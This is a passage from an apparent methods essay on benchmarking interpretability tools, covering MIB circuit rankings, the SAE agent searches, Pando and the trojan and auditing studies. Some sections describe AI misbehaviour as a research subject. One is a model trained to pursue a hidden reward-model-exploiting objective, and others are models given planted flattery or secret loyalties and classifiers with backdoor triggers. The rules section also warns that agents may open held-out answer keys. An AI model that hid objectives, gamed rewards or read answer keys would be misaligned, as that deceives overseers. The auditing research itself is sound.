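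Researchers can also use questions with less familiar answers. In *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the best of 131,072 candidate SAE features for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text. The agents had no internet access and could not see the evaluation texts or the experts' chosen features. They wrote their own test sentences and received only the features' activations and ranks.

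The best agents came close to the experts at finding features that separate the concept from other texts, scoring 92.9 compared with the experts' 98.9. They did much worse when the evaluators used the features to steer the model's output, where their best score was 31.5 compared with 57.8. Tan and colleagues see this as a weakness of the agents, which often misread their measurements. But the agents had no way to test steering during the search, and some of the expert features came from public collections chosen for steering. The gap may be partly due to the agents optimising for separation but also being scored on steering.

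### Working rules, and whether a noisy search is worth it

These cases support several rules for anyone who lets an agent develop a method:

- Run the unchanged starting code several times before the search, and don't accept gains smaller than the differences between those runs.
- Let the agent optimise on several versions of a testbed, and keep another kind of testbed for the end. New scenarios would not have exposed a dependence on Pando's decision trees.
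- Keep tests and answer keys where the agent can't open them. An instruction not to use them isn't enough.
- Record every look at the held-out results and every human suggestion. If anyone changes the search because of a held-out result, treat that material as development data.
- Read the winning code, then test each accepted change separately on new material. In the SAE search, sorting latents by frequency could transfer even if the LISTA encoder does not.

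In the comments on the SAE post, a co-author of the Gemini probe study suspected that many reported gains from automated research are luck, since AI systems can try far more ideas than people. The commenter pointed to another automated search, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which the last improvement was a change of random seed. The SAE developer agreed that much of this work will optimize for noise, but thought a search that is 90% noise is still worthwhile if the other 10% yields real insight.

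That is a good argument when validation is cheap and reliable. Suppose a search produces 100 promising ideas, of which 10 are real improvements, and 80% of the real ones and 5% of the rest pass a validation test. About 8 real and 4 or 5 false improvements would pass, so more than a third of the ideas that pass would be false. A second, independent test with the same pass rates would leave about 6 real improvements and almost no false ones. But at $1,000 per idea, the first round alone would cost $100,000, far more than the search. For SAEs, it would therefore make sense to test ideas on a varied set of synthetic models first, and spend the language-model budget on the few that work on all of them.

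## Comparing methods across many tasks and models

Comparing method rankings across several testbeds shows whether a method's lead depends on one of them. Many methods aren't tested this widely. *CircuitKIT* includes 13 circuit-finding algorithms but validates seven of them only on IOI in GPT-2 small. *MIB* reports scores for the same methods on several models and tasks, so anyone can check how well the rankings agree.

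### MIB's models, tasks and scores

MIB uses five models. Four are language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion), and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The fifth is a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit, following InterpBench's method. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer appears in the prompt, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC).

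Some models can't do some of the tasks. GPT-2 small gets 92% of IOI prompts right but at most 10% on any other task, so the comparison includes it only for IOI. The comparison leaves Qwen and Gemma out of arithmetic because they split numbers into single digits. The circuit results cover eleven combinations of task and language model, counting ARC's easy and hard questions as separate tasks.

On the language models, Mueller and colleagues score methods by circuit-model distance (CMD):

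CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here C_k is the circuit that a method returns when it may keep a share k of the model's connections, and f is faithfulness. They measure f at ten values of k from 0.1% to 100% and join the points with straight lines. The best possible CMD is 0. A second score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under f itself. Higher CPR is better, and a circuit can raise it by outperforming the full model.

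Random circuits scored a CMD of 0.75 on GPT-2. A method would get that score if its circuits' faithfulness stayed at 0 until they contained half of the connections, then rose in a straight line to 1. The distance from 1 would add up to 0.5 over the first half and 0.25 over the second. CMD gives little weight to small circuits. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0 up to 5% of the connections and 1 from 10% upwards would still score about 0.07. Yet researchers often want small circuits, and Rai and colleagues kept only the top 5%.

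The circuit in the purpose-trained model is known, so Mueller and colleagues use AUROC (area under the ROC curve), as Conmy and colleagues did for ACDC.

### Ten methods on three testbeds

The methods include exact edge patching, which tests every connection separately; EAP with three replacement values; and two versions of EAP-IG, one that interpolates the model's inputs and one that interpolates its activations. Node attribution patching (NAP) scores neurons instead of connections. Information flow routes (IFR) compares activations without ablating anything, and uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns which connections to keep.

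The table gives each method's score, with its rank in brackets. Tied methods share the average of their ranks.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | IOI in GPT-2, CMD | IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 (10) | 0.02 (1) | 0.49 (9) |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.73 (5) | 0.03 (3.5) | 0.15 (4) |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 (2) | 0.29 (7) | 0.18 (6) |
| EAP, trained constants | 0.77 (3) | 0.30 (8) | 0.16 (5) |
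| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 (6.5) | 0.03 (3.5) | 0.02 (2) |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 (1) | 0.03 (3.5) | 0.01 (1) |
| NAP | 0.30 (9) | 0.38 (9) | 0.33 (8) |
| NAP with integrated gradients | 0.62 (8) | 0.27 (6) | 0.20 (7) |
| IFR | 0.71 (6.5) | 0.42 (10) | 0.69 (10) |
| UGS | 0.74 (4) | 0.03 (3.5) | 0.03 (3) |
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact edge patching is best on GPT-2, second to last on Qwen, and worse than random on the known circuit. Spearman's rank correlation summarises how far two such rankings agree. For each method, take the difference d between its two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. Without ties, the correlation for n methods is

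ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For the known circuit and GPT-2, the squared rank differences add up to 165, of which exact patching alone contributes 81. The rank correlation is therefore 1 − 990/990 = 0, or −0.03 after adjusting for ties, so the ranking on one of these testbeds does not help predict the ranking on the other. Leaving out exact patching raises the correlation to 0.35.

Kendall's correlation, which Wang and colleagues used to compare the interpretability and steering scores of SAEs, is instead based on how many pairs keep or reverse their order. Of the 45 pairs of methods, 19 keep their order between the two testbeds, 19 reverse it, and 7 have a tie. Nine of the reversals involve exact patching.

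Ranks don't reflect the size of a gap, which matters here because exact patching leads on GPT-2 by only 0.01. Treating all five leading methods as tied would raise Spearman's correlation from −0.03 to 0.12.

The same calculation for other pairs of columns helps to locate the disagreement.

| Rankings compared | All ten methods | Without exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Known circuit and IOI in GPT-2 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
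| Known circuit and IOI in Qwen | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| IOI in GPT-2 and IOI in Qwen | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| IOI and multiple choice in Qwen | 0.88 | 0.83 |

These figures are rough because they compare only ten methods, several of which are variants of one another. With ten methods, two unrelated rankings will often have a correlation as high as 0.5 or as low as −0.5. Still, exact patching did badly on both Qwen tasks, so its fall has more to do with the change of model than with the task. The other nine methods rank almost the same on IOI in GPT-2 and Qwen, both scored by CMD, but these rankings agree less well with those based on AUROC.

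### Why rankings reverse

For most of the methods, the change of metric is a plausible explanation. Mueller and colleagues computed CMD by replacing all activations outside the circuit with counterfactual ones, and expected this to favour methods that use the same replacement when searching for circuits. Switching EAP from average to counterfactual activations improved its CMD on GPT-2 from 0.29 to 0.03 but lowered its AUROC on the known circuit from 0.78 to 0.73.

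Faithfulness scores can also rank the wrong circuit higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size that the same method had found for the same task. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched fewer of the full model's answers on new prompts. They also compared known circuits in InterpBench models with edited versions. In one model, the circuit that matched fewer answers had the better faithfulness score in 71.7% of comparisons with zero ablation, but in only 1.1% when ablation used activations from other prompts. These comparisons are limited because Geng and colleagues used 100 test prompts per task and also ablated the rest of the model when counting matching answers.

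Exact patching's rank also depends on the metric. On IOI in Qwen, it ranks ninth by CMD but third by CPR, scoring 1.21 on CPR while both versions of EAP-IG score 1.63. The two scores are for different circuits, because Mueller and colleagues chose connections by the absolute size of their effect for CMD and by their signed effect for CPR.

Exact patching's AUROC of 0.28 is also odd because it is well below 0.5, roughly what a method with no information about the circuit would score. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72, slightly above EAP-IG with inputs. The effects it measured therefore do seem to carry information about the circuit, but in the wrong direction. One possible cause is how positive and negative effects were converted into a ranking, which would be a fault in a setting rather than in the method. The result also comes from a single trained model.

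Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have scored worse because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. On their private test set, it scored 0.01 on GPT-2 and 0.48 on Qwen, which rules out luck with the test prompts but not with the few prompts used to find the circuits. Running EAP-IG on the same small sample would show how much the sample affects the scores.

They also note that exact patching measures connections one at a time, so it may mispredict the effect of removing many at once. That can't be the whole explanation, because EAP-IG also scores connections separately and did very well on Qwen. The two language models may organise the task differently.

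Overfitting is a less likely explanation, because exact patching has few settings that anyone could have tuned on GPT-2. A rank reversal alone can't show whether overfitting caused it. Finding the cause requires changing one thing at a time.

### A pattern that looked like overfitting

MIB also allows a more direct check for overfitting to familiar tasks. IOI and arithmetic are standard problems, unlike the two multiple-choice tasks. If researchers refined EAP into EAP-IG in ways that suit the standard problems, EAP-IG's advantage over EAP should be smaller on the multiple-choice tasks. The table shows average CMD for EAP with counterfactual activations and EAP-IG with inputs.

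| Tasks | EAP, public test | EAP-IG, public test | EAP, private test | EAP-IG, private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI and arithmetic | 0.052 | 0.020 | 0.052 | 0.022 |
| Multiple choice and ARC | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.125 | 0.107 |

On the private test data, EAP-IG does better than EAP on both the familiar and the unfamiliar tasks. On the public test data, it does better on the familiar tasks but slightly worse on the unfamiliar ones, as we would expect from overfitting. That reversal was small enough that a new set of questions removed it. Most of the change comes from ARC's easy questions in Llama, where EAP went from 0.11 on the public data to 0.20 on the private data.

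Factors other than overfitting could also explain its smaller lead on the unfamiliar tasks. For example, Mueller and colleagues had only 110 training examples for the simpler multiple-choice task, compared with 10,000 for IOI.

### Averages and best cases

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with inputs performs best on average. Its average CMD over the eleven public combinations of task and model is 0.068, compared with 0.075 for EAP. Without IOI in Qwen, where the two scored 0.02 and 0.15, EAP would be slightly ahead. The evidence from CPR is much stronger, because EAP-IG with inputs beats EAP in all eleven combinations. A reader who saw only the average CMD and CPR would miss this difference.

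An average can also hide a failure. EAP-IG with activations is best or tied for best in six of the eleven combinations, more than any other method, but poor scores of 0.30 and 0.37 on ARC in Llama raise its average to 0.095. It could suit IOI but not science questions like those in ARC.

Taking the best case can also change a ranking. MIB's other track evaluates methods that look for one variable inside an activation, such as the position of the correct answer. The researchers swap the supposed variable between two inputs and count how often the output changes as predicted. When they averaged the results over layers, distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the right directions from such swaps, came first in all but one comparison. SAE features were generally no better than the activation's ordinary coordinates.

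But DAS doesn't always score highest when methods are compared at their best layers. For the answer variable on ARC's easy questions in Gemma, DAS averaged 88% across layers and reached 94% in its best one. Swapping the entire activation, with no attempt to find the variable, averaged 63% but reached 100% in its best layer. In that layer, the test couldn't distinguish a method that finds the answer variable from one that swaps everything.

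### The same quirk, trained in different ways

Training more model organisms seems an easy way to enlarge a suite. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. Some of the difference might be due to how strongly each model showed its behaviour, which the researchers did not hold constant.

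*The Model Organism Lottery* describes an experiment on 61 models of about one billion parameters, each trained to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. The researchers used seven training procedures and two base models, OLMo-2 and Gemma 3, with some repeats and variants.

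Six of the procedures added the quirk to a finished model by training it on example conversations, documents, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each with and without unrelated text. The seventh added the quirk to a preference dataset used in OLMo's normal training, which is closer to how a model might acquire an unwanted habit by accident. The researchers adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

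They then looked for the quirks with four techniques:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Activation steering adds a vector to the activations and looks for changes in the text that the model writes.
- The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer directly into likely next words.
- The Jacobian lens does the same, but corrects for differences between layers.

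The techniques' effectiveness varied widely with the training procedure. Quirks introduced through OLMo's normal training process were often among the hardest to find. Mixing in unrelated text, which should make a quirk less conspicuous, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, it substantially lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

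The researchers also trained 96 "student" models on the outputs of models that had a quirk. The oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students of the trained models, compared with 41.1% in the trained models themselves. Quirks may be harder to identify in students because they are trained on their teacher's ordinary writing, not on the unnatural text that gave the teacher its quirk.

These results rank training procedures from easiest to hardest, and the rankings changed with the quirk, the base model and the technique. They do not directly show one interpretability technique overtaking another, because the four techniques are scored on different scales. But if different models are hard for different techniques, the gap between two techniques must depend on which models a benchmark contains. For example, OLMo's normal training made the Italian-food quirk hard to find with oracles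 and steering, but not with the logit lens.

Retraining with the data in a different order changed the scores much less than switching procedures did, which suggests that the differences between procedures came from quirks of the testbed rather than luck. However, the researchers repeated the training only for the cake-baking models, where the techniques found little, so the scores had less room to vary.

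### What ordinary questioning can find

A method that examines a model's internals is useful only if it reveals something harder to learn by talking to the model. Zhong and colleagues designed Pando to test this. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to follow hidden decision rules about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned a false explanation that names irrelevant fields, and a third learned no explanation.

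As in the automated search, each agent sees ten decisions and predicts others. Most agents also get one extra source of information, such as the output of an interpretability tool or the model's continuation of a sentence beginning "yes, because". The table shows how often the predictions were right.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
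| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Basic gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, but assumes the rule is a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the explanation is missing or false, the two gradient-based methods raise an agent's score by roughly 3 to 5 points over what it achieves from the ten decisions alone. They also improve its score when the explanation is true, but in that case asking the model works better than any interpretability tool. A benchmark without that comparison would have overstated the tools' usefulness.

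The last row is an even tougher baseline, a program that generates decision trees that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote. It uses no language model and has no access to the network's internals. With false explanations it gets within 0.2 points of RelP, which suggests that knowing the form of the rule helps about as much as seeing the gradients. Real auditors wouldn't know the form, so RelP could still be useful to them, but the result shows how much of the problem a good guess about the testbed can solve.

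Measuring only accuracy underestimates how much information the gradients provide. RelP beat the agent with no extra information by 4.7 points at predicting decisions when there was no explanation, but by 16.8 points at identifying which fields the rule uses. Finding the fields is easier than finding the exact thresholds, and an agent needs both to predict decisions. The lead in accuracy was 6.5 points for rules with two fields, but all methods did poorly on the harder rules with four.

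### Building a suite

To test whether a method works in general, researchers should first specify which models, kinds of task and kinds of answer the claim covers. Before running anything, they should then list the eligible tasks, group them so that familiar and unfamiliar tasks are separate, and draw some at random from each group. Otherwise, a developer could choose tasks after seeing the results and pick a set on which the new method performs best.

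Rules about which tasks are eligible can narrow a suite without anyone noticing. All eleven task-model combinations in MIB's circuit track have single-token answers, because multi-token answers are awkward to score. Rai and colleagues likewise tested arithmetic only in Llama, which treats each number as one token. Results from such suites may not apply to longer answers, and adding more single-token tasks won't show whether they do.

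The number of models or tasks in a benchmark can overstate how many independent tests it provides. Pando has 720 models but only three scenarios, one base model and one type of rule. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. MIB's eleven task-model combinations include four versions of IOI, and its two multiple-choice tasks have the same format. Related tests are still worth running, as the failed transfers between variants of IOI show, but they shouldn't count as entirely separate evidence.

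A cluster bootstrap accounts for this by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related results, instead of individual ones, to estimate uncertainty. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a study of how interpretability papers phrase their claims, uses it because each paper contributes several claims. A suite's developers can resample whole tasks in the same way.

On the public data for MIB's four tasks, EAP-IG's average lead over EAP in CMD was 0.038 on IOI, 0.010 on arithmetic, and −0.013 on each of the two multiple-choice tasks. The mean across tasks is 0.005 with a standard error of 0.012, so we can't tell from these data which method is better on a new task. As with inflation from selection, the remedy is to add tasks, because more prompts per task would barely help.

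Every task needs at least three baselines:

- A random answer shows where the scale starts. In MIB, IFR was worse than random circuits in three of the eleven combinations, which a ranking of methods alone would not reveal.
- A black-box baseline has the same examples and budget as the method but no access to the internals. In the quirk experiments, an investigator who read only ordinary outputs could often spot the submarine quirk in OLMo models trained on documents, so the researchers left those models out of their main results.
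- A simple rule that uses known features of the testbed, such as the vote among decision trees, shows how much a method could gain by exploiting them.

*The Model Organism Lottery* recommends training model organisms of each behaviour with several procedures, including distillation from other models, and matching how strongly the resulting models show the behaviour. A developer could then report each technique's score for every procedure and check whether the same technique leads across them.

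A report should give a method's score for each combination of task and model, its average score, and its worst score. Mueller and colleagues skipped runs that would have taken more than a week, so exact patching has scores for only three of the eleven combinations. Its average should be compared only with other methods' averages on those three.

### Should researchers keep using toy problems?

Researchers disagree about whether standard toy problems belong in such suites. Supporters point out that toy problems take little compute, anyone can run them, and sharing them makes papers comparable. A small problem can also isolate one difficulty. New ideas often perform badly at first, and few people would use much compute on them without some sign that they work. Supporters add that methods that don't scale can be dropped later.

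Critics reply that this second stage happens too rarely. They say the field has spent years explaining simple behaviours in small networks and has produced few tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. They also argue that toy problems leave out the hardest part of the work. A person can guess how a network might complete "John gave an apple to", then test the guess. But people use neural networks for problems whose solutions they can't write down, so success with an easily guessed mechanism may be weak evidence that a method will work on mechanisms that are hard to guess. Researchers also seldom explain why they chose a particular task, so they may have tried several and kept the one that worked.

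*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the search for deep theories of how models work but agrees with part of this criticism. It urges researchers to analyse problems that matter in themselves, not only toy problems chosen to illustrate a method in the hope that others will apply it.

MIB's results offer some support to both sides. Five methods scored 0.03 or better on IOI in GPT-2, the field's most familiar problem. Four of them were also the four best on IOI in Qwen, so the GPT-2 test, which takes less compute, would have been a good way to discard weak methods. The fifth, exact patching, came first on GPT-2 but ninth on Qwen. The GPT-2 test also could not separate the other four, which tied at 0.03 on GPT-2 but ranged from 0.01 to 0.15 on Qwen. This was an easy test of transfer, since the task and metric were the same on both models.

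IOI in GPT-2 is therefore reasonable as a first filter and for comparison with older papers, but it is a poor basis for choosing among the methods that pass. Developers will learn more if their next experiment uses another model and an unfamiliar task than if it measures a 0.01 difference on IOI more precisely.

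## Withholding inputs, tasks and models from method developers

Developers can tune a method on every task and model in a public suite, however many it contains. In a private test, someone else prevents this by withholding part of the material and scoring the method on it. Organisers can withhold inputs, tasks or whole models, and their choice determines which kinds of overfitting the test can detect.

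### Hidden inputs in MIB

MIB withholds some inputs from developers. Mueller and colleagues divided the data for each circuit task into four sets. Developers find circuits on the training set, choose settings on the validation set and use the public test set for quick checks. Only the organisers can see the private test set.

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
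| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ARC, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC, challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

The private IOI sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test sets, so a circuit that works only for names in those sets should score worse on the private sentences.

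To enter, a developer uploads to Hugging Face either an importance score for every connection or nine finished circuits, which keep between 0.1% and 50% of the connections. The organisers run the circuits on the private prompts and post the scores on a public leaderboard. Since entrants upload circuits and not code, nobody runs the method on anything new. The test shows whether a frozen circuit works on new prompts, the lowest of the four levels of newness.

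Fifty questions also give an imprecise answer. If an intervention works on a share p of n independent questions, the standard error of that share is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points with 50 questions and 0.9 with 1,000, so the 95% margins of error are about 8 and 2 points. The difference between the public and private scores contains the error of both, so with 50 questions in each set, a drop from 90% to 80% could easily be chance.

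Comparing two methods on the same 50 questions is more precise, because both face the same hard ones. But even if one method succeeds on every question where the other does, it needs six more successes, or 12 percentage points, for a significant lead in a two-sided sign test. These exact figures don't apply to CMD and CPR, which are based on averages of logit differences. Their sampling error still shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it would be about 4.5 times as large with 50 questions as with 1,000 if the questions were equally variable.

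### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language models, used the private sets for a competition. The rules in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) required entrants to develop on the public data and allowed two submissions a week. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that four teams entered ten methods. Three of the teams looked for circuits.

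- Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their best entry averages the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning, which they started from EAP-IG's scores to save time.
- A second team improved the step that turns scores into a circuit. It recomputed EAP-IG's scores on resampled training data and dropped connections whose effect kept changing sign. It also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for connections with positive effects.
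- A third team scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single connections.

The table shows private CPR scores, where higher is better, for the three combinations that entrants had to cover.

| Method | IOI in GPT-2 | IOI in Qwen | Multiple choice in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG with inputs (baseline) | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Combined methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Better edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
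| Path scores | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The combined method won on CPR. Its score of 2.43 means that its circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than GPT-2 itself does, so the win reflects how well it finds helpful components, not how accurately it describes the model. On CMD, which measures distance from the model, the edge-selection method did especially well on most tasks, scoring 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 and 0.01 in Qwen. But it scored 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, where EAP-IG had scored 0.14 on the public test. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won.

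Their own tables make the edge-selection method look better than the table above does. They label all the scores private, but the baseline scores are those Mueller and colleagues published for the public test set. These give EAP-IG a CPR on IOI of 1.85 in GPT-2 and 1.63 in Qwen, so the edge-selection method seems to beat it in both models. Against the private baseline, the edge-selection method ties in GPT-2 and is slightly behind in Qwen.

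The combined method shows no sign of overfitting to the public prompts. Its average CPR lead over EAP-IG was 0.21 on the public test and 0.24 on the private one. The multiple-choice scores were much less stable. Two other versions that Mondorf and colleagues entered tied at 0.99 on the 50 public questions but scored 1.16 and 0.79 on the 50 private ones. Some of that gap may come from differences in the evaluation setup, since the team could not exactly reproduce the baseline scores on the public data.

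The private test also gives little evidence of how well the combined method would do on a new task. For the Edge Pruning part, the team ran an automated search over settings on the validation data, separately for each model and task. The options they list allow 17,496 combinations, and the search chose different settings for each model and task. Anyone with a new task would have to repeat the search, and the team says it is unclear how well the approach carries over to other benchmarks or architectures.

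The path-based method is the clearest case of a failure that hidden prompts alone did not reveal. On IOI, it had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2, level with the best entries, but 0.57 in Qwen, where random circuits get 0.72. Both tests used private prompts with unfamiliar names and objects, so the method would have passed if the organisers had tested only GPT-2. Exact edge patching showed a similar decline from GPT-2 to Qwen in MIB's baseline results. The path-based method might have failed in Qwen because it was tuned on GPT-2, or because Qwen is deeper. The number of paths grows steeply with each layer, so a search can cover a smaller share of them in a deeper model.

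### When the method supplies the answer

The fourth team entered the track for finding a single variable inside an activation. The strongest baseline was DAS, which learns a rotation of the activation that puts the variable into a few coordinates. The team made two versions of DAS that add non-linear functions during training. On RAVEL, the task about facts such as a city's country, both versions raised the average success rate in Llama by 8 to 12 points, for example from 58% to 70% for the country. On multiple choice, the gains were at most 4 points, which is a small difference on a test with 50 questions. RAVEL has only one test set, so there is no public score to compare with a private one.

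Arad and colleagues warn that a method like this may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how far this can go. They tested a simple account of IOI in which the model keeps track of one variable, whether the name order is "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Their version of DAS works in four steps:

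1. Pass the activations from two sentences through a learned, reversible function.
2. Copy the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable from one to the other.
3. Reverse the function and let the model continue from the altered activation.
4. Check whether the model's answer changes as the account predicts.

When the function was a rotation, the swaps worked almost perfectly in a fully trained 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Earlier in training, their success rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do IOI. With an eight-layer non-linear network as the function, the swaps worked almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, when the model's weights were random. They also worked with this network in models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

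Sutter and colleagues used held-out test sentences throughout. A random network can't do IOI, but its activations still differ from one sentence to the next, so a powerful function can compute the name order from them and construct an activation that makes the network produce the desired answer. The function learns a rule that also holds for new sentences, so the function will score well on a private set of IOI prompts too. The score doesn't show whether the model or the function solved the task.

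For a good control, the organisers would train the same method, with the same settings and amount of data, on a randomly initialised copy of the network and report both scores. If the scores are equally high, the result is not evidence about what the trained model learned. On IOI, the rotation would pass this control and the eight-layer function would fail it. A second control is to use the method to search for a variable that plays no part in the task. Neither control proves that the model uses the variable being studied, since training can make information easier to extract for other reasons.

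MIB's organisers can't run the first control using only what entrants upload. They would also need the training code, because a function fitted to a trained Llama has to be trained again for an untrained one. The warning may apply less strongly to the 2025 entries than to Sutter and colleagues' functions, and running the control would settle whether it does. Arad and colleagues describe the extra network in the more complex version as active only during training, and the simpler version did about as well without it.

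### Planted flaws

Organisers can also hide something inside a model and ask people to find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, an image classifier. A trojan makes a network respond to a trigger with a wrong answer chosen in advance. For example, the network labelled any picture with a smiley-face patch "bullfrog". Four triggers were patches, four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as a jellybean texture, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork.

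The researchers planted them by fine-tuning on a dataset in which one image in 3,000 had a given patch or style and the wrong label. The patches and styles then triggered the wrong label on 82–100% of the test images, and the objects did so on 31–43%.

They first tested 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's decision. To make the task easy, they supplied images that already contained a patch trigger, then measured how closely the highlighted area matched the patch. Most of the tools struggled to beat an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using the network.

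They then tested nine methods that generate images from the network alone, without an example of the trigger. For each method, 100 people saw its ten best images for a trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

| Method | Average share correct | Smiley patch | Jellybean style | Sandwich |
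|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, made for finding trojans | 18% | 12% | 45% | 12% |
| Visualising the output neuron (best variant) | 37% | 97% | 1% | 25% |
| Robust adversarial patches | 47% | 62% | 6% | 99% |
| All nine together | 49% | 70% | 7% | 96% |

Robust adversarial patches, which are image fragments optimised to fool the network in many settings, came first among the single methods. Their average lead over the output-neuron method was 10 points, but the standard error across the 12 trojans was also about 10 points. Surveying more people would not reduce this uncertainty much, because most of it comes from which trojans are in the benchmark.

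The choice of judge mattered even more. When Casper and colleagues replaced the people with CLIP, an AI model that matches images with text and other images, the robust patches fell from first to last of the nine methods. People did better than CLIP overall, and the researchers recommend human trials until automated judges improve.

The survey hid the triggers from the people judging the images but not from the developers. The researchers adjusted TABOR's settings for their trojans. They also built two of the nine methods as variants of robust patches, which had done best among the seven existing methods. This doesn't seem to have helped much, as the two new methods averaged 42% and 39%. Still, the 12 triggers are now public, and anyone can tune on them.

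Entrants in a competition based on the benchmark could try to beat the record on the known trojans and could also look for four more whose triggers only the organisers knew. In their 2024 report, the organisers describe a new record on the known trojans but conclude that it is still hard to help people find trojans reliably.

A tool's failure to find a trojan is informative because planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues point out that training tends to tie the trigger very strongly to the wrong answer. But they are cautious about dismissing a tool that fails, since 12 trojans and one kind of survey cover only a small part of what such tools might be useful for.

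### A blind auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave investigators a language model without a list of options to choose from, unlike the trojan surveys. The researchers had trained the model to do whatever it believed would be favoured by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They first taught it about a set of supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

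Four teams looked for worrying behaviour in the model and tried to find its cause, without knowing the objective or the training method. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, using SAEs, searches through the training data and attempts to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

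This is a much more realistic test than recovering a published circuit, since the teams didn't know what kind of answer to expect. But it tests people, tools and access together, so it doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. The evidence that access helped is also weak. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without access.

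To measure what a single method adds, organisers would have to randomly assign teams to work with or without it, keeping everything else the same. Each group would need at least four teams for a significant result. If every team with the method succeeded and every team without it failed, a two-sided exact test would give p = 0.03 with four teams per group, but only p = 0.10 with three. Each team can audit a given model only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AuditBench's 56 models make more rounds possible, but their 14 behaviours are public, so the teams must consist of people or AI agents that haven't read about them.

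### Hidden tasks and newly made testbeds

MIB's private prompts all belong to tasks that developers know. Its two multiple-choice tasks were close to being hidden tasks when it came out, but publication ended that. To test a method on a hidden task, organisers have to run it themselves:

1. Entrants submit code that takes a model and a set of prompts and returns a circuit. Any search over settings has to be part of the code and stay within a fixed computing budget.
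2. After the deadline, the organisers choose the tasks or train the models.
3. They run every entry, and the baselines, with the same budget.
4. They publish the tasks, models and answers, and use new ones next time.

The first step would change what some entries consist of. For example, Mondorf and colleagues' method would have to search over its settings automatically on each new task, as a user would also have to do.

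If the organisers make the testbeds after the deadline, nothing can leak beforehand. If they need to prepare them earlier, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that lets anyone check later that the files haven't changed. Training time depends on the kind of testbed. A program compiled with Tracr requires no training, but MIB's one model with a known circuit took Mueller and colleagues 70 hours to train on an H100 GPU, so twenty such models would take 1,400 hours.

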